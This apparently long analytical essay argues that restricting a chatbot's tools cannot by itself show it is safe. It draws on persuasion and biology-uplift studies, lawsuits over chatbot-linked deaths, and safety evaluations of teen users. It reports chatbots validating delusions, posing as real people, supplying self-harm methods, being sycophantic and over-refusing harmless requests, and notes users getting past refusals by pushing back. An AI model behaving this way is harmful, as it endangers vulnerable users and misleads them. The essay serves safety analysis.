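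In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the AI models moved people about 13 points towards the position the models argued for. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed did. The AI's advantage seems to come from making more factual claims per conversation, and participants were bad at spotting the false ones.

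The last experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI had no tools that could take the money. It wrote text, and people gave more away. Because assignment was random, the text is almost certainly the reason. This result refutes the assumption behind the homework company's argument, that showing text to a person is not an effect.

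These experiments don't show that text is dangerous, because the researchers had told the models to persuade, only a pound was at stake, and giving to Save the Children isn't a harm. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give. This is reassuring about slow changes in political opinion, but less so about Wongbandue, who set out while he was still under the chatbot's influence, or about people who talk to the same chatbot every day, which the experiments didn't test.

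Chatbot text can also have little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

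So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed a real benefit. There were hints of a modest one. People with chatbots did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent) and generally got further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Newer models, or novices who are better at using them, might do better.

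The result still limits what anyone can claim about the effects of text. The models could describe a procedure, but the novices had to carry it out themselves, and both groups said YouTube had helped them most. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a novice couldn't tell they were wrong. Text has its largest effects when the reader only has to believe something or make an easy choice, such as giving away a pound, buying a chemical online or catching a train. When the harm requires skill, equipment and weeks of work, text is a small part of what the person needs.

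The novices' failure doesn't support a safety argument based only on permissions, because they failed due to the difficulty of laboratory work, not because the models lacked tools. A company that wanted to rely on that difficulty would have to present evidence of how hard each harm on its list is to cause.

### The reader's free decision

One objection would remain even if every log were public and every study had a control group. It is that somebody decided to act after reading the chatbot's words, and the injury followed from that decision. Unlike a car with no brakes, words influence people by giving them reasons, which they can weigh and reject. Lawyers have long recognised that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person can break the chain of causation. If readers' decisions didn't break it, every novelist and librarian would be a cause of whatever their readers did next.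 On this view, a company can admit that its chatbot influenced someone and still deny that the chatbot caused the harm.

This is a serious argument, and it may be right about the law for a healthy adult who has accurate information and time to think, but it covers few of the cases in the table. Setzer was 14, the judge found that Chail was psychotic by the day he entered the castle grounds, and Wongbandue was confused and had been falsely told that the chatbot was a real person. Suzanne Adams did not make the decision that led to her death; her son did. Some Claude users who regretted sending messages it had written said things like "it wasn't me", but people also say that after following a friend's bad advice, and nobody had forced these users to send the messages.

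A safety engineer doesn't need to win the argument about free will, because people can choose freely and still respond predictably as a group. She includes foreseeable human responses in the system she is analysing because the losses she wants to prevent depend on them. If an altimeter reads 500 feet too high and the pilot descends into a hill, he descended freely and for a good reason. The engineer still lists the altimeter as a hazard, because pilots predictably act on their instruments. Similarly, every participant in the donation experiment was free to keep the pound, and the average donation still rose measurably.

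The engineer's reply has to be limited to foreseeable responses, or it would condemn every kind of text. No company could plan for somebody who reads a poem about the sea and drowns himself. But a company can foresee that some children will believe a homework assistant, and OpenAI has published an estimate of how many of its users may be suicidal. Even for foreseeable responses, the reply only shows that they belong in the analysis. Engineering alone can't answer how much risk is acceptable, or how far a company should restrict what competent adults can read to protect people who are less able to judge.

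Moral responsibility is also a separate question. The judge in Chail's case held him significantly responsible for what he did and also accepted that a chatbot's words had affected his actions. These findings are consistent because blame depends on what people knew, intended and could control. An adult who ignores three clear warnings may deserve all the blame for his injury, but the company would still need to know how many users ignore warnings.

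## Which hazards a permissions argument leaves open

A reviewer who accepts that a chatbot's words can contribute to an injury still needs to know which dangers to look for after the company removes every tool. The table compares the main cases, and its last column shows whether the same events could have happened if the system could only exchange typed messages with its user. "Allegedly" marks a claim from an untested complaint.

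| Case | What the system could do besides write | Who came to harm | What the text did | Did the user mean harm? | Does the path survive without tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | Speak aloud, possibly remember | The user, aged 14 | Allegedly kept up a romance and asked him to come home | Only to himself | Yes |
| Adam Raine | Remember, read images, search the web | The user, aged 16 | Allegedly gave information on methods, validated his intent and discouraged him from telling his family | Only to himself | Yes, for most of the exchanges |
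| Jaswant Singh Chail | Show a companion on screen | Nobody (the Queen was the target) | Approved of his plan, though one reply helped to stop him | Yes | Yes |
| Suzanne Adams | Remember | The user's mother, then the user | Confirmed his delusions about her | Not in the public chats | Yes |
| Florida State University | Possibly search the web | Two people killed, six injured | Allegedly answered questions about timing and a pistol | Allegedly | Probably |
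| Tumbler Ridge | Not public | Eight people, then the user | Mostly not public | Yes | Unclear |
| Bromide poisoning | Nothing relevant known | The user | Probably named bromide as a substitute for chloride | No | Yes |
| Sam Nelson | Remember | The user | Gave doses alongside warnings | No | Yes |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | Nothing known | The user | Claimed to be a real woman and gave an address | No | Yes |
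| Scam networks | Make images | Strangers | Wrote and translated messages | Yes | Yes, except for forged documents |

Eight of the ten answers in the last column are yes, two with a qualification. These cases became known largely because of what a chatbot wrote, so the count doesn't show what share of AI harms in general come from words rather than tools. The answers about intent vary much more. Setzer and Raine were a danger only to themselves, and three users meant no harm. A safeguard designed to detect malicious users would have missed all five, and offering a crisis line would not stop a scammer.

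### Seven hazards

These cases involve seven hazards, identified from the text's effects and from the actions nobody took in response. Each can exist in a system with no tools.

- Dangerous information: the system supplies facts or instructions that make an injury easier to cause. Raine's questions about methods are the clearest example, if the complaint is accurate.
- Wrong advice: the system recommends something that is unsafe for the person asking, even if it would be right for somebody else. The answer about bromide may have been good chemistry.
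- Validation of a harmful belief or plan: the system agrees with something false or approves of something dangerous, as ChatGPT did when Adams's son suspected the printer.
- False claims about identity: the system presents itself as a human, or as having a profession or ability that it lacks. Wongbandue's chatbot claimed to be real, and Setzer's mother alleges that Character.AI's chatbots also posed as "a licensed psychotherapist", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025).
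- Help with deceiving or attacking others: the system does part of the work for a user who wants to hurt someone else, as it did for the scam networks.
- Failure to warn or refer: the system or the company has signs of serious danger, and nobody who could help finds out. OpenAI's staff had such signs before the Tumbler Ridge attack.
- Effects that build up: replies that might each be tolerable add up to a dangerous influence over a long conversation or many separate ones, as Setzer's months of role-play may have done.

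Validation is easy to underestimate because a model can validate a belief without agreeing outright. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. A model that responds with interested questions could subtly reinforce the idea. The hazard may also exist without prior mental illness. Allan Brooks's lawyers allege in his *Amended Complaint* (2025) that he had no earlier mental illness when ChatGPT drew him into delusions.

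Edelson PC, the Raines' lawyers, quote OpenAI's own results for how well GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. It scored 100 per cent on tests that used single messages and 73.5 per cent on dialogues of several turns. The dialogue tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference. But a company that had run only the single-message tests could have shown a reviewer a perfect score.

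The hazards often occur together. Raine's case allegedly involved at least four of them, which is one reason to doubt that any single control would have prevented all ten cases. A perfect filter for dangerous information would not have changed Wongbandue's conversation. A truthful answer about whether the chatbot was a person might have saved him, but the harm Raine's parents describe didn't depend on their son mistaking ChatGPT for a person.

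The list above isn't complete. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) draws on a public database of AI incidents and sorts 52 cases in which a chatbot's output led, or could have led, to a bad outcome into ten categories. Several match the hazards above, but one that doesn't is the performative utterance, where the chatbot's words commit its owner to something, as when a chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. The paper also describes how Air Canada lost a small amount of money when it had to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund.

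Stanley and Lettie have no separate category for failure to warn, probably because they selected incidents by what the chatbot had written, which leaves out warnings that were never sent. Their list also needs some care as evidence. For example, they write that Replika "convinced" Chail to try to kill the Queen, although he had the plan before he installed the app. They do acknowledge that most reports of harm to users' wellbeing assume the harm without firm evidence.

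### The broad claim and the limited claim

Wongbandue's death alone disproves the broad claim that a system with suitably restricted permissions cannot cause serious harm of any kind. The homework company can't repair the claim by tightening permissions further, because in most of these cases text output is the only important thing left to remove.

These cases do not contradict the limited claim that restricting permissions prevents the harms that would need those permissions. No system in these cases used a tool that had been taken away from it. This is weak support, because nobody in these cases is known to have tried to make a chatbot exceed its permissions. The engineering reasons for enforcing limits outside the model are better support.

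Permissions may also have prevented harms that don't appear in any table of cases, since a harm that didn't happen produces no lawsuit. If ChatGPT had been able to send email from the account of Adams's son, it might have sent his accusations to her friends. If it had been able to place orders for Nelson, he might have obtained more drugs with less effort. These examples are speculative, but restrictions exist to prevent this kind of harm, and reading the ten cases as a reason to give chatbots more access would be a bad mistake.

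The cases also don't show that text is as dangerous as tool use. Text does nothing until someone reads it and acts, and most readers of a bad answer probably ignore it, check it or never need it. An agent with access to a payment system can send money before anyone reads its output, and can repeat the mistake across thousands of accounts. Comparing the two would require the rate of serious harm per use for each, which these cases can't provide.

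### The reply from scope

A defender of permission-only arguments can accept all of this and reply that those arguments were never meant to cover such harms. The safety cases that researchers propose for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) often cover only catastrophes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) covers only risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption to the social and political order. In its sample safety case, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The worst single event among the ten cases killed eight people besides the attacker. On this view, the Raine and Wongbandue cases don't count against such a safety case because they fall outside its scope.

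There are good reasons for this narrow scope. People use general-purpose models for almost anything, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. A well-supported claim about a few terrible outcomes is more useful than a vague promise about all outcomes. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks because companies' safety frameworks already did. The defender could add that courts, consumer law and medical regulators exist to deal with individual injuries, and that a document that tried to cover those injuries too would cover none of them properly.

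The reply correctly describes what these researchers claimed. A teenager's death does not refute an argument about events with 1,000 deaths. But the reply does little to help the homework company, because the school asked about its pupils. Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases could also address other risks, and their method allows a school to count one injured pupil as a loss.

Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely mostly on inability arguments, supported by tests showing that the model itself lacks certain dangerous capabilities. A list of tools the model hasn't been given can't replace those tests, so the company also can't justify a permission-only argument by adopting their focus on catastrophes.

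Counting deaths by event also misses harm spread across many small events. If a chatbot contributed to three deaths a day, each in a different home, it would contribute to about 1,100 deaths a year without ever causing an event with 1,000 deaths. (The rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one.) Buhl and colleagues partly recognize this problem in a footnote. They accept that safety cases may need separate arguments about the diffuse effects of widespread use, but they leave these aside because companies' frameworks focus on capabilities.

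The later critique comes from safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI have moved too far from the practice of older industries. They mainly object that developers justify a finished model at release instead of building the argument from design through to retirement. They also question which hazards a safety case should cover. Safety engineers have long worried about physical and environmental harm, and increasingly consider some psychological harm. Feakins and colleagues point out that a badly aligned model could do much damage short of catastrophe, such as the psychological harm that sycophancy could cause.

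Their discussion of remaining risks shows how a narrow scope can hide a harm. In their example, a developer trains a model on human feedback so that it is less likely to give out information about weapons. The same training can make the model more sycophantic, and whoever is responsible for the risk may decide to accept that, which may well be reasonable. But if the safety case covers only catastrophes, it includes the reduction in weapons risk but omits the increase in sycophancy, so a reader can't tell that anyone accepted one to get the other.

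Feakins and colleagues partly share this narrow scope. The top-level goal in their worked example is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They presumably chose it to match the papers they were criticising, but the example doesn't show what a safety case for ordinary injuries would look like.

### When the conclusion travels without its scope

Suppose a developer writes a careful safety case and concludes that its model, deployed without tools, poses no unacceptable risk of an event that kills 1,000 people. A reseller shortens this in its brochure to "independently reviewed and found safe". The homework company repeats the phrase to the school, which takes it to mean that the answers won't hurt a pupil. A limited claim has become a broad one without any new evidence, though each person may have thought they were only summarising.

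The school could challenge this with the same defeater as before, a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim, but only if it knew that a scope existed. Buhl and colleagues ask developers to state the scope in detail, including the intended setting, the assumptions and the uses that the safety case doesn't cover. This is partly to help companies that build products on the model deal with the risks left out, so in this example the brochure dropped the sentence the school most needed.

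Stating the scope of a safety case isn't always enough, either. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a safety case might exclude, and add that the developer may need to address how it will prevent that use. OpenAI's terms contained a similar exclusion, but it did not protect the man who developed bromism.

### Text and catastrophic losses

The literature that limits its scope to catastrophes doesn't support the defender's last position, that permissions are at least enough to rule those out. One of the two hazardous events in the example by Feakins and colleagues is output relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which they define as the model giving such material to users inappropriately or by mistake. This hazard requires only text, and it appears alongside deception by the model itself as a possible route to catastrophe. Their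 suggested controls include filtering the training data, training the model not to reveal what it has learned, monitoring its output and verifying who its users are. Verifying users restricts access to the model, but none of these controls takes a tool away from it.

This doesn't prove that text could cause a catastrophe. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, though newer models might help them more. Whatever the evidence shows, the risk depends on what the model knows, what its users can do with it and how hard the remaining steps are, and a list of permissions doesn't include any of this information.

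Effects that build up over many conversations might matter here too. A user who wanted help with a weapon could spread his questions over several chats so that each looked harmless alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this problem for suicide and violence against others, where a request may look benign unless the model can take an earlier chat into account. The company says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. It reports no catastrophic case of this kind, so extending the methods to those areas would be a precaution for now.

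Mass persuasion is a more speculative route to catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues count serious disruption to the political order as a catastrophic loss, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could in principle shift many opinions slightly at once. But the persuasion experiments measured effects on individuals, which mostly faded within months, and no one has shown such an effect on a whole society.

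### Limits that might have changed the outcome

A few restrictions might have helped by limiting what the model receives, how long people talk to it or who may use it, but none of them removes a tool that acted on the world.

Memory is the most complicated, because it can deepen a user's attachment but also preserve warning signs. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's own tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 39 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 70 to 97 per cent or from 20 to 28. The improvement is still encouraging, and it suggests limiting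 the memory that makes a chatbot more intimate while keeping what helps it detect danger.

A limit on session length might have helped Raine. His parents' lawyers say that his sessions often ran past 2 a.m. and that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. By August 2025 ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions, but users can ignore these. In their suit, the Raines ask that OpenAI end conversations automatically when methods of suicide or self-harm come up, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). That rule would probably have stopped some of the worst replies, at the risk of leaving a suicidal person alone. No session limit would have protected the man with bromism if he read just one reply, and Wongbandue's chats were already short.

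Blocking image uploads would probably have mattered less, since Raine could have described his photographs in words.

Reliably keeping minors out is the restriction most likely to have changed an outcome. With that restriction, Setzer would not have had those conversations on the app. The Raines' suit also asks for mandatory age checks and parental consent. Excluding minors would not have protected Wongbandue, who was 76, or Adams, whose son was 56.

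The defender can count all four limits as permissions, but he then needs a different kind of evidence. A company can decide that an assistant needs no access to email by looking at its task. To decide whether two hours of conversation a day is safe for a 15-year-old, it needs evidence about what the model writes in that time and how it affects users of that age.

### Powers the system lacked

ChatGPT had no way to contact Raine's parents, and lacking that power may have made things worse for him. At the time of the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI's policy let staff report imminent threats against others to the police, but not a risk of self-harm, because the conversations were private. This is defensible on privacy grounds, but it left the user as the only person who could tell anyone about the risk.

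OpenAI has since added some of the missing power to alert other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, much like the alerts to parents, that lets an adult nominate someone for the company to notify. ChatGPT tells the user beforehand that it may contact this person. The company aims to complete its review in under an hour. That would have been too long on Setzer's last evening, but his messages over the previous months might have prompted an earlier alert.

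In a permission-only argument, Trusted Contact, like the alerts to parents, would count only as an added risk. Whether it reduces deaths is unknown. It depends on users choosing to enrol and contacts accepting, and OpenAI warns in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that it is not an emergency service.

The alerts also cover only self-harm, so even if Adams's son had nominated his mother, an alert would not have told her what he and ChatGPT believed about her. OpenAI could refer threats against others to the police, but it might not do so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Jane Doe, whose former partner allegedly stalked her, alleges that OpenAI called her report about him "extremely serious and troubling" and then took no further action. In Wongbandue's case, an alert would have added little because his family already knew that he was leaving.

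## What a safety case for a chatbot has to add

The school that asked the homework company for evidence may still want the assistant, but it can't judge from a list of hazards whether pupils can use the assistant safely. The company also has to argue that it keeps each hazard acceptably small. Suppose the company now supplies thousands of schools and has a million weekly users aged 13 to 17, and the assistant still only exchanges typed messages. The top claim of its safety case is that the assistant is acceptably safe for these pupils to use for schoolwork. The losses are the death or injury of a pupil, an injury a pupil causes to somebody else, and a leak of pupil records.

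### Five branches

| Claim | Evidence the school should ask for | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't reach pupil records, the web or anyone outside the chat | Attempts by engineers to make the installed version do these things | An update adds browsing, and nobody revises the list |
| Its replies rarely make a foreseeable danger worse | Long test conversations that clinicians helped to write and grade, and a trial with real pupils | Good scores that come only from single messages or from an older model |
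| Only pupils aged 13 to 17 use it, and they use it for schoolwork | Account records, and a sample of what pupils really ask | Shared logins, or many pupils who treat it as a confidant |
| Monitoring finds most conversations in which a pupil is in danger | The rates of missed cases and of false alarms | A classifier that scores each message separately |
| When monitoring finds danger, somebody who can help finds out in time | Timed drills, including at night and in the holidays | Alerts that go to an inbox nobody reads at weekends |

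The safety case keeps the permissions claim because it has the best support. The claim addresses almost all of the risk to pupil records, and it simplifies the other branches of the argument, since nobody has to study what the assistant might do with an email account.

The extra branches make the whole argument less certain. If the company is 95 per cent sure of each of the five branches, and the branches are independent, it can be only about 77 per cent sure of the whole argument.

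Monitoring is probably the hardest claim to support. A company usually studies the conversations its classifier flagged, which reveal false alarms but not missed cases. To find missed cases, someone has to read conversations the classifier passed. If 0.15 per cent of pupils show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a reviewer would have to read that week's conversations from about 67,000 randomly chosen pupils to find 100 such pupils. That is expensive and very intrusive. Simulated conversations avoid both problems, but a real pupil may hint at danger in ways the simulation doesn't include.

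The last branch can fail even if the other four hold. Pupils do homework in the evening, when the staff member who receives the alerts has probably gone home. The company could alert parents instead, as OpenAI does for linked accounts, but it would need another contact for pupils whose parents are the danger.

Most of this evidence also stops applying when the model changes. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", a document used only to rubber-stamp a decision. They compare frontier models with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test flights didn't crash. The homework company presumably buys its model from a larger developer, so it would need that developer's evidence about the model's training as well as its own tests.

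### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 0.15 per cent of the million pupils show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. If each of these 1,500 pupils receives one reply to a message showing these signs, and 91 per cent of replies meet the standard, about 135 pupils get an inadequate reply.

The assistant leaves 135 pupils with an inadequate reply even though it has no tools. An assistant with email and browsing that wrote the same replies would fail the same number of pupils, though its tools might add other dangers.

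All three inputs are uncertain. Pupils may confide in a homework assistant less than people confide in ChatGPT. The 91 per cent comes from deliberately difficult conversations, so replies in ordinary conversations may well be better. If 99 per cent of replies were adequate, the number would fall to 15. But few people in distress stop after one reply. If each pupil received ten replies and the failures were independent, about 143 pupils would get at least one inadequate reply at the 99 per cent rate, and about 916 at the 91 per cent rate. An inadequate reply is not itself an injury, so none of these figures is a forecast of deaths.

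### What the 91 per cent measures

The 91 per cent score for self-harm is from OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of an updated GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models grade each reply by checking whether it contains anything the company's policy disallows. For self-harm, the addendum reports two narrower scores, 93.3 per cent for conversations about intent and 89.0 per cent for requests for instructions, but not the 91 per cent. The announcement's other two headline scores, for psychosis and emotional reliance, match the addendum, so the 91 per cent probably comes from the same kind of check.

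A reply can pass this check without being much help. For example, a kind, harmless reply that doesn't ask whether the pupil is safe tonight might contain nothing disallowed. Clinicians also compared 630 replies on self-harm and suicide, and found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. That supports the claim of improvement, although by then GPT-4o was easy to improve on.

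Part of the improvement may have been noise. In the addendum, the score for intent rose from 87.4 per cent for the August version to 93.3 for the October one, but in OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.1, both versions scored 89.3. The gain on requests for instructions appeared again in the system card, from 85.8 to 94.3. OpenAI had warned that these tests might change, and a school that saw only the addendum would have been too confident about the gain on intent.

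### Newer scores

OpenAI has since added tests in which a language model plays a distressed and adversarial user over a long conversation. The grader checks every reply, and the score is the share that comply with policy. The table gives the self-harm results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update published in August.

| Model | May report | August report |
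|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | Not listed | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Not listed | 90.1% |

Two models' scores fell by between 7 and 11 points from one report to the next. OpenAI says that scores from different reports aren't generally comparable, because the tests and graders change. Within the August report, the newer model scored 90.1 per cent on this test and the model it replaced scored 96.7, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI saw no matching rise in bad replies when it tried the newer model on live users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This is reassuring, but a live trial can easily miss a rare failure, particularly if it relies on the same kind of classifier to find it.

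A school would probably care most about the scores for users under 18, which OpenAI published for the first time in that report. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7 per cent on self-harm but only 80.8 per cent on eating disorders, up from 63.5 for the June model. OpenAI reports that the model's differences from the GPT-5.5 versions were not statistically significant. If that includes the 17-point rise on eating disorders, the test must be small. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claimed improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for teenagers, the largest being in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities.

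OpenAI evaluates its own work in all these reports. It runs many of the tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, so those scores are a fair guide to the model but not to the whole product.

### An outside test with simulated teenagers

In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), researchers at Vals AI and Stanford University tested 18 chatbots from several companies. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the software copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, if the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. A second language model then graded the chatbots' replies against 22 criteria.

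The chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the test with an instruction that gave the user's age range and asked the chatbot to put a teenager's safety first, the failure rate fell to 24.9 per cent. The homework company knows its users' ages, so it could add such an instruction now at almost no cost. Its choice of model also matters, since failure rates without the instruction ranged from 14.0 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

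The instruction worked much better on some hazards than on others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, though many of the remaining replies met the criterion only in part. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent, so an assistant told that its user is a teenager can avoid role-playing as a girlfriend but may still miss those signs.

Chatbots also failed more often when the user resisted. Without the instruction, chatbots that had set a limit failed about 12 percentage points more often on substance misuse when the teenager pushed back than when he accepted the limit. Sam Nelson got past refusals in much the same way. Failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when the teenager turned down outside help.

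Mock and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that nine of the chatbots recorded before replying. When a chatbot noticed a risk but didn't plan every required step, its reply failed in 58 per cent of cases, hardly better than the 66 per cent when it missed the risk. When it noticed the risk and planned all the steps, 14 per cent of replies failed. Part of that gap may be because easier cases are also easier to plan for. Still, testing only whether a model can recognise danger would leave out most of what the pupil needs.

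These failure rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's scores. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any copy of the conversation, and they counted missed steps as well as harmful statements. They reached the chatbots through APIs, so the results don't cover alerts or other protections in a company's own app. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic. The grader matched the majority of clinicians on 91 per cent of judgements, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of the replies was only moderate, and the researchers measured it on just 58 ratings.

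The homework company could run an outside test itself. VERA-MH is an open-source program that simulates users at risk of suicide and has a language model grade the chatbot's replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared its grades with clinicians' grades and found support for its reliability, so it is a good way to check each update. But like the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, it can't replace a test with real people.

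### Treating text as a permission

A defender of permission-only arguments might try to account for all of this by treating "show text to a pupil" as another permission, which the company can grant narrowly or withhold.

This works well for limits that a program can enforce without reading the conversation. The company could require a school login, close the assistant at 9 p.m., end each session after 40 minutes and cap daily messages. Once the company had chosen the numbers, these limits would be as reliable as not giving the assistant an email function.

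A limit on topics is different, because a classifier or another model has to decide what each message is about and whether the reply is acceptable. A pupil who asks why Juliet stabs herself is doing English homework, but one who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas may or may not be revising chemistry. The limit holds only as often as those decisions are right, so the company still has to measure error rates.

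Stanley and Lettie describe a useful compromise in which the system gives approved answers to certain high-stakes questions and leaves the rest to the language model. A clinician could write the reply to a pupil who mentions suicide, so the model wouldn't have to generate it. But the system would still have to recognise the message, and the chatbots in SAFE-Teen often missed indirect hints. Approving every answer in advance would mean giving up the language model, and Stanley and Lettie note that researchers have had trouble showing that older chatbots, which work this way, are any better than a page of frequently asked questions.

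### Medical software that only informs

Medical regulators have dealt for years with software that only gives information. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, sorts medical software into four risk categories based on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software informs a decision, drives it, or itself diagnoses or treats. Software that only informs falls in the lowest category, or the second lowest if the condition is critical. Regulators therefore accept part of the defender's point, that information is usually less dangerous than action, but they still assign this software a risk category.

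In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to keep a log of each hazard, its possible effects and the controls against it. The manufacturer must also write a clinical safety case and have a qualified clinician approve it. These duties apply even if the system only displays text. The homework company could keep a hazard log in almost the same format, with a row for each hazard that limiting the chatbot's permissions doesn't prevent.

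American law is more lenient towards advice, but only when the advice is for health professionals. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it advises health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients can't use that exemption. The distinction is sensible, and it resembles the one between a user who approves an email she asked for and a pupil who doesn't know the answer. But the law leaves a large gap, because whether software counts as a device depends mainly on its intended use. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker disclaims medical purposes may therefore fall outside the rules even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

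### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have started to regulate what companion chatbots write and to whom. One of the main examples is California's *SB243*, in force since January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human. They must also maintain procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to direct users to crisis lines. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI and suggest a break. They must also take measures to prevent the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains.

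All of these duties would apply to a chatbot with no tools. They correspond roughly to the branches on replies, users and monitoring, but the law requires much less evidence than a safety case would. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, and the Daily Journal notes that the law doesn't say which methods are suitable. From July 2027 they will also have to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number is easy to collect, but a high count doesn't show that a chatbot is safe. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died by suicide.

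Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law covers companion chatbots, so an assistant that actually sticks to homework may not be covered.

China's internet regulator went further on the duty to respond in a draft of its 2026 rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of suicide, and required the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact. It also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. A text-only chatbot without staff behind it could not have complied, because the draft treated the lack of any way to call for help as a defect.

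### What the safeguards cost

False alarms would take up most of the reviewers' time. Suppose the homework company's classifier catches 90 per cent of the 1,500 pupils at risk each week and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. (Both rates are invented.) It would flag 1,350 pupils correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. If each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 47 full-time reviewers. Reviewers who see seven false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss every alert. Raising the threshold would reduce the work but miss more pupils.

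Monitoring also reduces pupils' privacy, which can make them less safe. Mock and colleagues cite research finding that adolescents often fear that telling a provider about self-harm will lead to a call to their parents. A pupil who knows the school may read his messages might say nothing, or move to an app that doesn't monitor him. Notes on earlier chats can also be wrong. OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own tests, so some presumably contain mistakes. A false note that a pupil is suicidal could affect how the assistant answers him later.

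The easiest way to avoid bad replies is to refuse more often, but an assistant that refused every question about death would fail the pupil writing about *Hamlet* and the one whose grandmother has just died. It is possible to reduce both bad replies and needless refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones than its predecessors. If so, part of the over-refusal in earlier models came from poor judgement rather than necessary caution. The homework company should publish how often its assistant gives bad replies and how often it refuses harmless requests, since either rate is easy to improve by making the other worse.

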